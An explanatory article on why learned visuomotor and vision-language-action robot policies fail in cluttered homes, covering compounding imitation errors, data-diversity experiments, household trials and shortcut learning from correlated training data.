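# How Learned Robot Policies Fail in Cluttered Homes

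## What a learned robot policy is and what a home demands of it

A learned visuomotor policy is a neural network that maps camera images and a robot's own joint readings to motor commands. Robots running such networks now fold towels, load dishwashers and make beds, mostly in demonstrations and small trials. To teach a task, a person steers the robot through it by remote control, often hundreds of times, while a computer records the camera images and the movements. Training then adjusts the network until it reproduces the recorded movements from the images. This method is called imitation learning, and its simplest form, fitting the network directly to the recordings, is called behaviour cloning. Many recent policies start from a model that already relates pictures to text from the web, so they also take instructions in words. Roboticists call these vision-language-action models, or VLAs.

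Older robots mostly use an engineered controller made of separately designed parts: an object detector locates the mug, a motion planner computes a path to it, and a joint controller follows the path. An end-to-end policy is a single trained network that turns images into motor commands. An engineer can therefore teach it a new task without writing new code, but has no detector output to check when the arm moves toward the wrong object.

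Learned policies have exceeded some expert expectations. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of robot challenges said he had thought that inserting a key and spreading peanut butter would require force sensing. The company Physical Intelligence did both with cameras alone. CBS News's *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* reported in August 2026 that Tau Robotics was renting out cleaning humanoids at $30 an hour in a pilot open to 1,000 San Francisco households. Yet in unfamiliar, cluttered rooms, learned policies take the wrong object, move erratically and act on misinterpreted instructions, and researchers disagree about why.

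### One control cycle

*π0* (Black, Brown et al., 2024) describes a VLA with a typical control cycle. The network receives two or three colour images from the robot's cameras, the instruction as text, and a list of joint angles. It returns a sequence of 50 future actions, called an action chunk, which covers one second of motion at 50 actions per second. The robot executes some or all of the chunk, the cameras take new images, and the network computes the next chunk from them. To carry a mug across a kitchen, the robot repeats this cycle until it delivers the mug or somebody stops it.

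The joint readings matter because the same picture and instruction can call for different movements, depending on how the robot is standing. When Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed this input from a household humanoid's policy in *ω-0*, its success rate fell, and turning, stepping and bending were affected most. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), the successor to π0, adds a step before generating motion. Given "clean the bedroom", the network first produces a short text such as "pick up the pillow", then generates a one-second chunk of motion for that smaller task.

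A robot can execute all or part of a chunk before taking new images, and taking them more often helps only if they change the next chunk. *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls the length of the chunk the prediction horizon and the part the robot carries out the execution horizon. In the paper, a robot arm controlled by π0.5 picked cubes from a conveyor belt, using chunks of 20 actions at 20 actions per second. An early training checkpoint did best when the arm executed five actions, or a quarter of a second of movement, before taking a new image. A later checkpoint did best with 15 actions because it had learned to start each chunk slowly, and frequent replanning made the arm repeat the slow start without getting up to speed.

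Computing a chunk also takes time. The robot can stand still while the network computes (synchronous execution) or keep carrying out the old chunk (asynchronous execution). With ten actions per cycle, the synchronous policies succeeded in 20% of conveyor trials and the asynchronous ones in 60 to 75%. Each setting had only 15 to 20 trials, but a gap that wide is probably not just noise. In asynchronous execution, however, the new chunk is based on an image taken before the latest movement, and it may begin some distance from where the arm now is, which makes the arm jump.

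Policies also differ in their action generator, the part that produces the numbers in the chunk, and each type produces bad motion in its own way. A regression generator outputs the whole chunk directly and is trained to reduce the difference between its numbers and the recorded ones. A token generator represents movement with a fixed vocabulary of codes and chooses them one after another, as a language model chooses words. A diffusion or flow-matching generator starts from random noise and refines it into a chunk over several small steps (ten in π0).

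### What imitation optimises, and how small errors grow

Write π for a policy, s for a situation the robot is in, and ℓ(s, π) for the disagreement between the policy's action and the expert's action in that situation. Behaviour cloning solves this problem:

minimise the average of ℓ(s, π) over the situations **the expert** visited.

The owner of a robot wants the solution to a slightly different one:

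minimise the average of ℓ(s, π) over the situations **the policy itself** brings about.

The two averages agree as long as the robot stays on the paths the expert took. After a mistake, the robot may face an arrangement of arm and objects that no recording contains. Low training error does not guarantee low error in such out-of-distribution situations, meaning those unlike the training data.

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how much worse than the expert a learned policy can do. If a task has T steps, each with a loss between 0 (fine) and 1 (failed), and the policy errs with average probability ε per step in the situations the expert encounters, its total loss can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. The bound is tight, so on some tasks the gap does grow with the square of the task's length.

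With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, or one error in a thousand steps, the ceiling is 100 × 100 × 0.001 = 10 lost steps out of 100 on average. A policy reaches this ceiling if all its errors fall on the first step and it never recovers. An average error rate of 0.001 over 100 steps then allows a 10% chance of a wrong first move, so one run in ten fails from start to finish. If the errors are spread evenly instead, about 9.5% of runs contain at least one. A policy that never recovers loses about half of each such run, which comes to roughly 4.9 steps when averaged over all runs. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the quadratic growth to the policy's inability to get back on track after its first mistake.

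The classic remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell presented in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010).

1. Train a policy on the expert's recordings.
2. Let that policy act, so that it reaches situations of its own making.
3. Have the expert label each of those situations with the right action.
4. Add the labelled situations to the data, retrain, and repeat.

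The guarantee becomes uTε, where ε now measures error in the situations the policy itself reaches, and u is the most steps a single wrong action can lose if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With u = 1, the example gives 100 × 0.001 = 0.1 lost steps, a hundredth of the earlier bound. If the gripper nudges a mug two centimetres sideways, an expert recovers in a moment and u is small. If the mug goes over the edge of the counter, no expert can recover it, so u approaches T and the bound again grows quadratically. The 2020 paper proved that, without further assumptions, no algorithm avoids quadratic growth, even one that can consult the expert as it learns.

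Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros., and their bounds describe the worst case for a generic learner. Two later practices weaken the effect. The first is to execute actions in chunks, which reduces the number of decisions. A one-minute task at 50 actions per second has 3,000 steps, but only 60 decisions if the robot executes one-second chunks in full. A bad decision then lasts a whole second, so the error per decision may not stay the same. The second is to train on broad data that includes mistakes and their repair. Black and colleagues argue that clean demonstrations do not teach recovery because they seldom contain mistakes. They therefore pre-trained π0 on a mixture that included about 10,000 hours of their own robot data, then refined it on clean demonstrations. Neither practice removes the mismatch between the situations the expert encounters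 and those the policy encounters.

### What a home adds to a laboratory

Laboratory tests typically take place in easy conditions. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Zhang, Qi and Zheng, 2025) tested four policies on a two-armed robot at a workbench one metre square, with constant overhead lighting and a white tabletop to reduce visual distractions. Even there, small changes could sharply reduce success rates. ACT, a policy trained from scratch for each task, cleaned a dish in 86% of trials when the objects lay where they had in the demonstrations. Its success rate fell to 36% when the objects were moved, and to 12% when the dishes were also new. π0, which had broad pre-training, scored 87%, 85% and 81% in the same three conditions. Pre-training helps a policy tolerate moved and unfamiliar objects on a clean table.

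Homes vary in much more than the position of a dish, and they keep changing. Owners buy new pans and rearrange the furniture. Objects hide one another, and the robot's own arm or tool blocks its camera. Requests are incomplete. "Tidy up" doesn't specify what belongs where, so the robot needs the common sense to know, for example, that shoes do not go on the bed. People walk through the scene and move things while the robot is partway through a chunk of actions. Physical Intelligence also attributes the fact that commercial robots have mostly stayed in factories and warehouses to this variability, since the objects and their locations there are fixed in advance.

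Rivière and Denain (2026) reviewed public robot demonstrations and deployments for the research group Epoch AI in February 2026. Their review, *Where Autonomy Works*, places each task in one of five categories: early research stage, significant limits in lab, validated in lab, pilot deployment and production deployment. No household task on their list reached either deployment category.

| Household task | Rating, February 2026 | Main reason |
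|---|---|---|
| Cook simple meals | Early research stage | Single skills only, such as grilling meat; no robot had learned new recipes from a few examples |
| Water plants | Significant limits in lab | Spills, water on leaves, no test on new plants or in new places |
| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits in lab | Robots had done parts of the job, and none had done all of it |
| Take out the trash | Significant limits in lab | No robot had removed the bag from an indoor bin or closed it |
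| Fold basic laundry | Validated in lab | 95% success on T-shirts and shorts, 75% on harder items such as jeans |
| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in lab | All parts shown, with evidence from new homes, but often not at the first try |

Picking items in warehouses, by contrast, got the top rating, with reliability above 99%. Rivière and Denain attribute the difference to the surroundings. Factories and warehouses can be adapted to their robots and kept stable, whereas a household robot has to cope with novel objects and arrangements, which they call the key bottleneck. The same gap exists within laundry. One company's robot folded more than 200,000 towels for commercial clients with a 99% acceptance rate, but towels are more uniform than a family's wash. Speed mattered less to the ratings, since a slow robot can work while its owner is out.

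The ratings are judgements that rely on footage companies chose to publish, so the two better grades may overstate what the robots can do. The ratings are also ten months old. In September 2026 the company Figure reported that its humanoids completed 56% of household trials in 30 unfamiliar homes. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, compares this with 9% for a version without Figure's human-behaviour data.

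### One request, five places to fail

Suppose a robot is in a kitchen for the first time and someone says "bring me the red mug". The counter holds a kettle, a red cereal box, three mugs of different colours and a drying rack with plates. The robot must find the mug, reach it, grip it, carry it and hand it over. One attempt at the task, from start to finish, is called a rollout.

A policy can go wrong before the arm has moved far. Connecting the words "red mug" to the right object on the counter is called grounding, and if it fails, the robot heads for the cereal box or the blue mug. The robot can also do the wrong task. In one of Zhang and colleagues' rollouts, the command to put a sponge in a pot set off the dish-cleaning routine, which the policy had learned from the same set of demonstrations. Policies also do worse with longer commands. In their simulator, π0 picked up a blue cube about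 75% of the time when told only to do that, but about 35% of the time when told to put the blue cube on top of the red one, although both tasks start with the same movement.

Even if the arm heads for the right mug, the grasp may be blocked or missed. If a plate is in front of the handle, the robot has to approach the mug differently or move the plate first, and a policy with no demonstrations of either may push through. Grasps also miss when nothing is in the way. Two of the policies in the benchmark brought the gripper to roughly the right place about 80% of the time and then failed because it was off by less than a centimetre.

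The arm may move erratically, jumping between one chunk of actions and the next, hesitating, or stalling over the mug the way the conveyor robot did. On an empty table this delays the task by a few seconds, but near glasses it can break something, and near a person it can cause injury.

Now suppose the red mug is in the dishwasher. A policy like π0 returns a chunk of actions for whatever images and words it receives. It would learn to decline only if its training data included examples of declining, and demonstrators mostly record themselves doing tasks, so the robot will most likely fetch something else. Physical Intelligence says its robots could in future ask for help in unfamiliar situations.

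The robot can still drop the mug near the end of the task, if its grip loosens on the way across the room or the gripper opens just before the mug is over the table. A policy that receives only the current image and joint readings, as π0 and ω-0 do, has no record that the robot was holding a mug ten seconds ago. If the mug slips out of the camera's view, the robot may complete the delivery with an empty gripper.

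Zhang and colleagues counted how often most of these failures occurred by replaying 180 failed trials, real and simulated, and assigning each to its earliest cause. Missed or misaligned grasps made up 32%, badly timed releases 18%, drift over long tasks 15%, and failures to follow the instruction 10%. Most of the remaining quarter came from faults inside the model, such as misjudged depth. Errors of geometry and timing thus caused far more of these failures than misunderstanding did. But the trials took place on tidy tables with few objects to confuse, and every task was one the robot could in principle do. A crowded counter has more objects the robot could take by mistake, so the 10% is probably too low for a home. The count also has no category for requests the robot cannot carry out, such as one for the mug in the dishwasher.

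There are three competing views of why such failures happen. On the data-gap view, a policy fails in situations its training recordings barely cover, and recordings from more homes, objects and robots will fix this. On the shortcut view, imitation teaches a policy to rely on cues that merely accompanied the right action in training, an error researchers call causal confusion, so more recordings of the same kind won't fix it. On the engineered-system view, a learned policy will always fail occasionally, so a home robot needs separately specified parts around the policy to check, limit or stop its actions.

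## The view that failures are gaps in the training data

Physical Intelligence and Figure argue most forcefully that failures are gaps in the training data. Experiments can test this view. If it is right, removing varied data should hurt a policy most with unfamiliar things, and adding homes should help even when the total amount of data stays the same.

### Taking data away from π0.5

Physical Intelligence ran both tests on π0.5. The robots had two arms on a wheeled base, and only about 400 hours of the training data came from such robots, in about 100 homes. In the first phase of training, 97.6% of the examples came from other sources, including arms fixed to tables in a wider range of homes, laboratory robots of various designs, and web material such as captioned pictures. The company also trained versions that each lacked one of these three sources.

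In each trial a robot faced five objects in a kitchen it had never trained in, and received an instruction to put one of them in a drawer or a sink. The testers set the target farther away than the rest, so a policy that could not interpret the instruction would choose correctly only about 20% of the time. The follow rate counts how often the robot took the named object, and the success rate how often the object ended up in the right place. Some objects belonged to familiar categories, such as scissors and bowls. Others, such as a funnel, a pill bottle and safety goggles, belonged to categories absent from the training set. Physical Intelligence published these rates in April 2025:

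| Training data | Familiar categories: follow rate | Familiar categories: success | New categories: follow rate | New categories: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 86% | 83% | 94% | 94% |
| No web data | 86% | 82% | 80% | 74% |
| No laboratory robots | 74% | 67% | 67% | 49% |
| No fixed arms in other homes | 66% | 57% | 33% | 31% |

Without training data from fixed arms in other homes, the follow rate fell by 20 points for familiar object categories and by 61 points for new ones, to 33%, which is not far above guessing. Web data made no difference to the follow rate for familiar objects but raised it by 14 points for new ones, presumably because captioned pictures show what objects such as funnels look like. The version trained without laboratory robot data took the right new object 67% of the time but put it away only 49% of the time. The full model scored higher on new objects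 than on familiar ones, but only the familiar set included the sink, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. The instructions were also short and plain, and π0.5 has failed other tests in which researchers swapped the instruction.

For the second test, the company varied the number of locations in the wheeled-robot data from 3 to 104. It kept the number of distinct samples equal so that any gain would come from variety. Average performance on four chores generally rose with the number of locations. At 104 locations, it was similar to that of a control policy trained on recordings from the test homes. But a policy trained on those recordings without the other data sources did significantly worse.

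The match with the control is strong evidence that variety helps, but it also limits how much data from more homes can help. If a policy already trained on the rooms does about as well, unfamiliar rooms no longer explain most of the remaining mistakes. π0.5 sometimes opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away, and its arm could hide the spill it was supposed to wipe. Physical Intelligence recommends larger datasets and better mixtures, but also memory, which is a change to the network's design.

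### Which extra data helps

Physical Intelligence compared only a few of its own data mixtures. Lin, Arora and colleagues trained 89 policies for *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies* (2026), mostly to find out which kinds of added data help. They started with 523 hours of recordings from the robot they wanted to control, covering 403 tasks. They then added pictures with text, written descriptions of the robot's movements, recordings from other robots, human videos, or robot movements converted into discrete codes. They tested the policies in 58,000 rollouts in simulation and 2,835 on real robots.

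Pictures with text, written descriptions and other robots' recordings all made policies better at doing new tasks, following instructions, and handling changed lighting, textures and distracting objects. Discrete codes brought no significant gain, and one coding scheme, FAST, worsened performance on new tasks. π0.5 uses FAST in its first training phase, so the two groups' training methods conflict on this point. Lin and colleagues say FAST might help with much more robot data.

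Adding broad data helped in unfamiliar conditions, as expected if failures come from gaps in the training data. None of the additions significantly changed performance on tasks already in the training data, which the policy still sometimes failed.

The most useful additions also worked together. A policy trained on all of them completed an average of 69.4% of each real-world instruction task, with six to eight objects on the table. After 200 more demonstrations of each of three long jobs, such as pouring ingredients into a soup, it completed 90.2% on average. Policies without the broad data mostly failed the same jobs because they were imprecise, for example not lining up a cap with its bottle. Missed grasps were the largest group in Zhang and colleagues' failure count, so this gain in precision matters more for a home than better vocabulary would.

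### Learning from people, tested in 30 rented homes

Robot recordings are slow to collect because somebody has to steer a robot through each one. Figure instead collects recordings of people, who already do chores every day. In *Project Go-Big*, Figure announced a partnership with Brookfield, which owns more than 100,000 homes, to build a varied dataset for training humanoids. The dataset, called Index, now grows by about 35 minutes of human activity every second, according to *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务* from the Chinese news service 腾讯科技. That is roughly 50,000 hours a day, compared with the 10,000 hours of robot data used to train π0.

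Human hands differ from robot grippers, and recordings of people don't automatically help a robot learn. Lin and colleagues converted human videos into inferred movement codes, which helped only when they had little robot data. Physical Intelligence found that the benefit of human recordings depends on what the policy has already learned. The network's internal representations of human and robot recordings formed separate groups without pre-training, but overlapped as robot pre-training became larger and more varied. Performance in new settings rose along with the overlap.

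Figure published its test of Index on 17 September 2026, in a post titled "Helix 2.5: Zero-Shot 30-Home Generalization". The company rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had robots tidy a living room, fold towels and make a bed. It compared Helix 2.5, the model that controls its humanoids, with a policy of the same design that was trained on the same chore recordings but not pre-trained on Index. The counts below come from PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean developer forum.

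| Chore | What counted as success | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy the living room | All 13 to 15 toys in the basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Fold towels | All four folded and in the basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Make the bed | Two pillows and both duvet corners at the head, duvet spread out | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

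Figure's text gives the lower total as 9%, though its counts come to 8.3%. Under its strict scoring, a robot failed if it folded a towel but left it out of the basket, or if a person had to step in for safety. The time limit was one minute for each toy and three for each towel. People scattered the toys and crumpled the bedding again before each trial, and 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site, describes the evaluation as blind. Physical Intelligence gave partial credit for chores and left cancelled trials out of its averages, so the two companies' percentages are not comparable.

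Adcock (2026), Figure's chief executive, described the robots as "doing tasks without any new training". "Zero-shot" here refers only to the homes and the objects. Figure collected no data in the 30 homes, and an AI model and then human reviewers checked that the test toys, towels and bedding did not appear in the chore recordings. Figure had already taught all three chores with recordings from other places, and it used a separate policy for each chore, adapted from the shared base model. The test therefore shows robots doing known chores in unfamiliar homes, but not working out chores they had never practised.

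The comparison also favors Index somewhat, because the losing policy started from random numbers, whereas Figure's previous model, Helix 02, started from a network that already related pictures to text. The jump from 8% to 56% is the gain from pre-training on human recordings over no pre-training, and the gain over a web-trained starting point could be smaller. Figure gives one comparison with Helix 02, in which the new model reached a similar success rate in 30 unseen homes with half as much chore data, even though Helix 02 had trained on recordings from the place where it worked.

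According to 腾讯科技, Figure also says that pre-training on Index taught the robot to recover from mistakes. When a grasp or a fold went wrong, the robot could step back, change its stance or walk round to the other side of the bed. If Figure is right, pre-training on Index should also slow the compounding of errors that Ross and Bagnell analysed.

### Practice on the robot itself

Broad recordings did little to improve performance on familiar tasks in Lin and colleagues' experiments. For those tasks, supporters of the data-gap view propose letting the robot practise. The second phase of π0.5's training used only successful robot recordings, so it included no failed attempts. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence published π\*0.6, which also learns from its failures. It is trained with reinforcement learning, which scores what a system did and makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely.

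The method works in rounds. The robot attempts a task by itself while a person watches and takes over by remote control if it gets into trouble. A second network learns from the recorded attempts to estimate how close the robot is to finishing. The training software labels a movement good if it raised that estimate more than expected, and bad otherwise. It always labels the person's corrections good. The policy then trains on all the movements, with the label as part of its input, so it learns what both kinds look like. In use it always receives the label "good", so it produces the better kind.

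On some of the hardest tasks, practice cut failures by half or more, and one robot made espresso drinks for 13 hours. Like DAgger, practice collects data from situations the policy itself brings about. But it improves performance on the task the robot practises, under similar conditions, and somebody has to supervise. A robot can repeat a bad grasp on a towel hundreds of times with little damage, but a bad grasp can break a wine glass.

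### The 44% that failed

Helix 2.5 failed 183 of its 420 trials, or 44%, with a sampling error of about five points. Figure had chosen the chores in these trials and trained the model for them, and a household would ask for many others. Three days after the announcement, 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reported that others in the industry were saying the model did not generalise at all. That claim is too strong, since the same chore recordings produced nearly seven times as many successes with pre-training as without it, in homes that neither policy had seen. The objection that a 56% success rate is far from useful is harder to answer.

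Part of the 44% comes from the all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a room has 14 toys and the robot has the same, independent chance of putting each one away. A 40% chance of clearing the room then implies about a 94% chance per toy, since 0.937^14 ≈ 0.40. The policy without Index clears 5% of rooms, which implies about 81% per toy. Pre-training therefore cut failures per toy about threefold, from about 19% to 6%. To clear 99 rooms in 100, the robot could miss only about one toy in 1,400, which would require failures per toy to fall another 90-fold.

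Figure replies that improvement is predictable. According to 腾讯科技, the company trained four models on nested portions of Index, the largest eight times the size of the smallest, and kept the model size and the later training on chores fixed. With each doubling of the data, the error in predicting the robot's next action fell smoothly. Figure used the smaller models to forecast the largest one's error before training it, and the forecast was off by 0.54% of the total change over the eightfold range. If the trend holds, further progress depends on collecting more data on human activity and buying more computing power, and Figure has committed $3.5 billion to computing power.

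The trend is evidence that models can still learn more from human recordings. But it covers only three doublings of the data, and it measures prediction error, not how well robots clear rooms. Even on the generous assumption that each doubling halves the failures per toy, a 90-fold cut would take about 90 times as much data. Prediction error is also an average over every recorded moment, and most moments in a chore are ordinary reaching and carrying. A model can get better at those while still making rare, serious mistakes as often as before. If the shortcut view is right, more recordings of the same kind could even entrench some of those mistakes.

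## The view that imitation teaches shortcuts

The shortcut view starts from the fact that behaviour cloning trains a policy to match recorded actions. Any cue that helps the policy do this lowers the training error, even if the demonstrator paid no attention to it. The policy can therefore learn to make the right movement in response to the wrong cue.

### The brake light

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) sets out this idea with an example of two networks that learn to drive from recordings of a human driver. The networks have the same design, but one receives images of the windshield and dashboard, while the other receives the same images with the dashboard blacked out. Both match the recorded driving closely, but only the second drives well on the road. The dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the first network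 learns to brake when the light is on. When that network is driving, the light comes on only after it brakes, so nothing triggers the first press of the pedal.

The first network, which sees the light, does worse despite having more information. In ordinary prediction, an extra input rarely does much harm because the test data contain the same coincidences as the training data. But a policy's actions change what it sees next, so the coincidence no longer holds. Testing the network on unused recordings won't expose the fault, because the light predicts braking just as well in those recordings.

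De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in two simple control tasks and three video games by adding the previous action to the policy's input. These policies either needed many more demonstrations to match policies without the extra input or never matched them. In Pong, they predicted the actions in held-out demonstrations more accurately but scored lower. The paper also cites a simulated driving experiment in which a network given the car's recent path predicted the driver's actions better but needed 2.9 human interventions, compared with 1.3 for the network without it.

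A robot arm's readings of its own position can act as a shortcut, like the brake light. In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained π0 to put a pen in a holder on a table 80 cm high. Every demonstration used the same table, so the position of the hand was enough to predict the next movement. The policy succeeded in all 30 trials at that height and in none of the 60 trials at 72 cm and 90 cm. Shifting the position reading to make up for the new table height raised this to all 60. With no position reading, the policy succeeded in 30 of 30 trials on the lower table and 17 of 30 on the higher one, and wide-angle wrist cameras raised the 17 to 29.

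Leaving the readings out does not always help. The household humanoid running ω-0 did worse without them. Zhao and colleagues' version also depended on commands that move the gripper relative to its current position, and on cameras that keep the relevant objects in view.

De Haan and colleagues' remedy is intervention, which means changing something and observing the result, because recordings alone often can't show which of two things that occur together is the cause. The method splits the input into n separate factors and trains one network with random subsets of them hidden, so that the network contains a policy for each of the 2ⁿ subsets. It then looks for the right subset in one of two ways. Either an expert labels the situations in which the policies disagree most, or the policies each attempt the task and the software compares their total scores.

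In the two control tasks, trying out candidate policies identified the true causes within tens of attempts. Asking an expert for labels also worked there, and took far fewer labels than DAgger, but it failed in the video games. The method needs input that is already separated into distinct factors, so for the games the researchers first compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers. An image of a cluttered counter is unlikely to compress so neatly, and trying out wrong policies is riskier in a kitchen than in Pong.

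### Two kitchens

Suppose a team records 200 demonstrations in two kitchens, one blue and one white. A mug and a bowl stand on the counter in both, and each demonstration comes with an instruction to fetch one of them. The team can divide the work in two ways:

| | Paired: mug | Paired: bowl | Crossed: mug | Crossed: bowl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue kitchen | 100 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| White kitchen | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |

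With the paired recordings, a policy that ignores the instruction and looks only at the walls can reach for the right object in all 200 demonstrations. Using the instruction would then not lower its training error, and more paired recordings would not change that. If someone asks for the bowl in the blue kitchen, the policy may well fetch the mug. With the same number of crossed recordings, the walls predict the object only half the time, so the policy has to use the instruction to lower its error.

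Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) give a general form of this argument in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*. They write u for the factors that should determine the action, such as the instruction and the object's position, and v for those that should not, such as the background and the camera's viewpoint. The two are independent in the training data if p(u, v) = p(u)p(v), meaning every combination occurs as often as chance would produce it. Otherwise, v carries information about u, and a policy can use it as a shortcut. In the paired design, p(mug, blue) is 1/2 while p(mug)p(blue) is 1/4. In the crossed design, both are 1/4.

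To measure the dependence, Xing and colleagues use normalised mutual information:

Ī(u, v) = 2I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v))

Here H is entropy, the number of bits needed to specify a factor, and I is the number of bits of information that one factor gives about the other. The object and the kitchen each take one bit to specify. In the paired design, knowing the kitchen is enough to identify the object, so I = 1 and Ī = 2 × 1 / (1 + 1) = 1. In the crossed design, the kitchen gives no information about the object, so Ī = 0.

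### How pooled datasets create the dependence

Nobody sets out to pair kitchens with objects, but pooling data from many laboratories has a similar effect. Xing and colleagues examined 27 sub-datasets from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of more than a million robot recordings. Most of the sub-datasets cover fewer than ten tasks. Of some 182,000 tasks in total, only 165 appear in more than one sub-dataset. The dependence arises in three steps:

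1. A laboratory usually records with the same few cameras, tables and backgrounds, so the look of an image identifies the sub-dataset it came from.
2. The sub-dataset contains only a few tasks, so knowing it narrows down what the robot is about to do.
3. The look of the image therefore predicts the action without the instruction.

The second step is stronger when each sub-dataset has little variety. For two sub-datasets that share no objects and no backgrounds, Xing and colleagues prove that Ī = 4 / (C + 4), where C is the sum, over both sub-datasets, of the entropies of u and v. The paired kitchens have C = 0, so Ī = 1. If each kitchen had four objects of its own, recorded equally often, C would be 4 and Ī would fall to 0.5. The kitchen would still reveal which four objects were possible, but a guess based on it would be right only a quarter of the time. More variety within each kitchen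 would weaken the cue, but removing it would require overlap between the kitchens.

The overlap also has to be fairly even. In Xing and colleagues' second formula, an upper limit on Ī for overlapping sub-datasets, an object or background counts as shared if it appears in both, however rarely. Suppose one team picks the mug 90% of the time and, independently, works in the blue kitchen 90% of the time, while another team favours the bowl and the white kitchen just as strongly. The formula gives a dependence of zero, yet the kitchen correctly predicts the object in 82% of the recordings.

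Xing and colleagues show that the more two sub-datasets differ in some factor, the more a simple linear model relies on that factor after its first training update. In Open X-Embodiment, images differ more between sub-datasets than instructions do, so a network probably learns to rely on visual cues before instructions.

The team tested this in a simulator with a bowl in different positions. The training data had two sub-datasets, each with its own range of camera viewpoints and its own bowl positions, and the test swapped the pairing. Three kinds of policy, including a pre-trained π0, went from no successes to some as the team widened the range of viewpoints within each sub-dataset or moved the two ranges closer together. But when the team raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten and tied each one to a single task, adding pairings along with variety, the success rate of one policy,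 MiniVLA, dropped to zero.

On a real arm, the team trained π0 with 20 demonstrations of one object filmed by the left camera and 20 of another filmed by the right, then swapped the cameras. Human raters gave each trial a shortcut score of 1 if the robot did the task paired with the camera in training, 0 if it attempted the task it had been told to do, and 0.5 if they couldn't tell.

| Change to the training data | Shortcut score | Success with cameras swapped |
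|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 20% |
| A third object, filmed by both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| Computer-generated views from the other camera | 0.15 | 55% |

The third object worked as a bridge, even though the team still filmed each of the first two tasks with only one camera. But it also added demonstrations, so some of the benefit could come from having more data. The generated views added no new robot movements, which makes them better evidence that the structure of the data matters. The difference between the two remedies may be noise, since each condition had only ten trials.

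### Some networks take the shortcut and others do not

The dependence in the data makes a shortcut possible, but the network also affects whether a policy takes it. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, repeated the simulator test with several models on the same data. With the viewpoints far apart and the pairing swapped, π0 went for the wrong bowl position in 99% of trials and π0.5 in 100%. SmolVLA, a much smaller model, never did, though it completed the right task only 10% of the time. Replacing SmolVLA's image-and-text model was enough to produce the shortcut in some versions.

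The same team proposes a remedy that needs no new recordings. During training, a second network learns to predict the task from the image features alone, while the policy's image-processing layers learn to make that prediction fail. This makes the instruction the more reliable cue to the task. π0's shortcut rate fell from 99% to 0%, and its success rate with swapped pairings rose from 0% to 48%. π0.5 improved in only two of three training runs, and its success rate in the familiar pairings fell from 66% to 45%. The researchers chose the strength of the method partly by its results on swapped pairings, which makes the method look better in these figures. Every test involved just two tasks.

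Policies can also learn shortcuts from words. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes policies that had learned to move down when given the word "red", because the red object had always been at the bottom.

### The reply: diversity is the cure

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, reject the causal explanation. They point out that the policy in de Haan and colleagues' tests could see everything that influenced the expert, so no hidden cause was misleading it. Behaviour cloning would recover the right policy given unlimited data covering every situation and a network able to represent the expert. They attribute the failures to limited data or an unsuitable network, together with the drift into unfamiliar situations that Bagnell, one of the paper's coauthors, had earlier described with Ross.

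This is correct, but covering every situation is hard. However many paired recordings there are, none of them shows anyone fetching the bowl in the blue kitchen. Spencer and colleagues also accept that cloning would fail even with unlimited data if the expert responded to something the policy could not see. In a home, that could happen when the person steering the robot looks directly at a counter that the robot's arm is hiding from its camera.

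The data camp's best evidence is *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), which draws on more than 40,000 demonstrations and over 15,000 real-world trials. Policies for four tasks, trained in 32 environments with one object and 50 demonstrations in each, succeeded about 90% of the time in new places with new objects. Adding demonstrations in the same environments soon stopped helping. The paper recommends collecting data in as many environments as possible, with a single object in each.

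This resembles the paired design, but it did no harm because each policy had one task and received no instruction. A policy that always pours water does not need to infer its task from the room. If a household robot learned to pour in one set of rooms and wipe in another, the same approach could produce the shortcut.

The kind of variety in the training data also matters. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, pre-trained policies on three different tenths of one large dataset and scored them on four chores. The policy trained on a tenth of the scenarios averaged 0.33, and the one trained on the tenth of the tasks most relevant to the chores averaged 0.36. The policy trained on a tenth of the recordings of every task averaged 0.46, even though its data held fewer examples of the needed skills. But differences in how fast the demonstrators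 moved hurt the policies' performance. Correcting for them improved performance by 15%, the same gain as using 2.5 times as much pre-training data.

Physical Intelligence now accepts part of the shortcut argument. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) write in *π0.7* that a model will often ignore language in a scene where the robot always did the same thing. They tested this by asking the robot to reverse a recorded habit, putting the trash in the dish bin and the dishes in the trash. π0.7 did significantly better than the company's earlier models. Its training data were broader, but each recording was also labeled for quality and speed, and the company says that simply adding such mixed data does not work.

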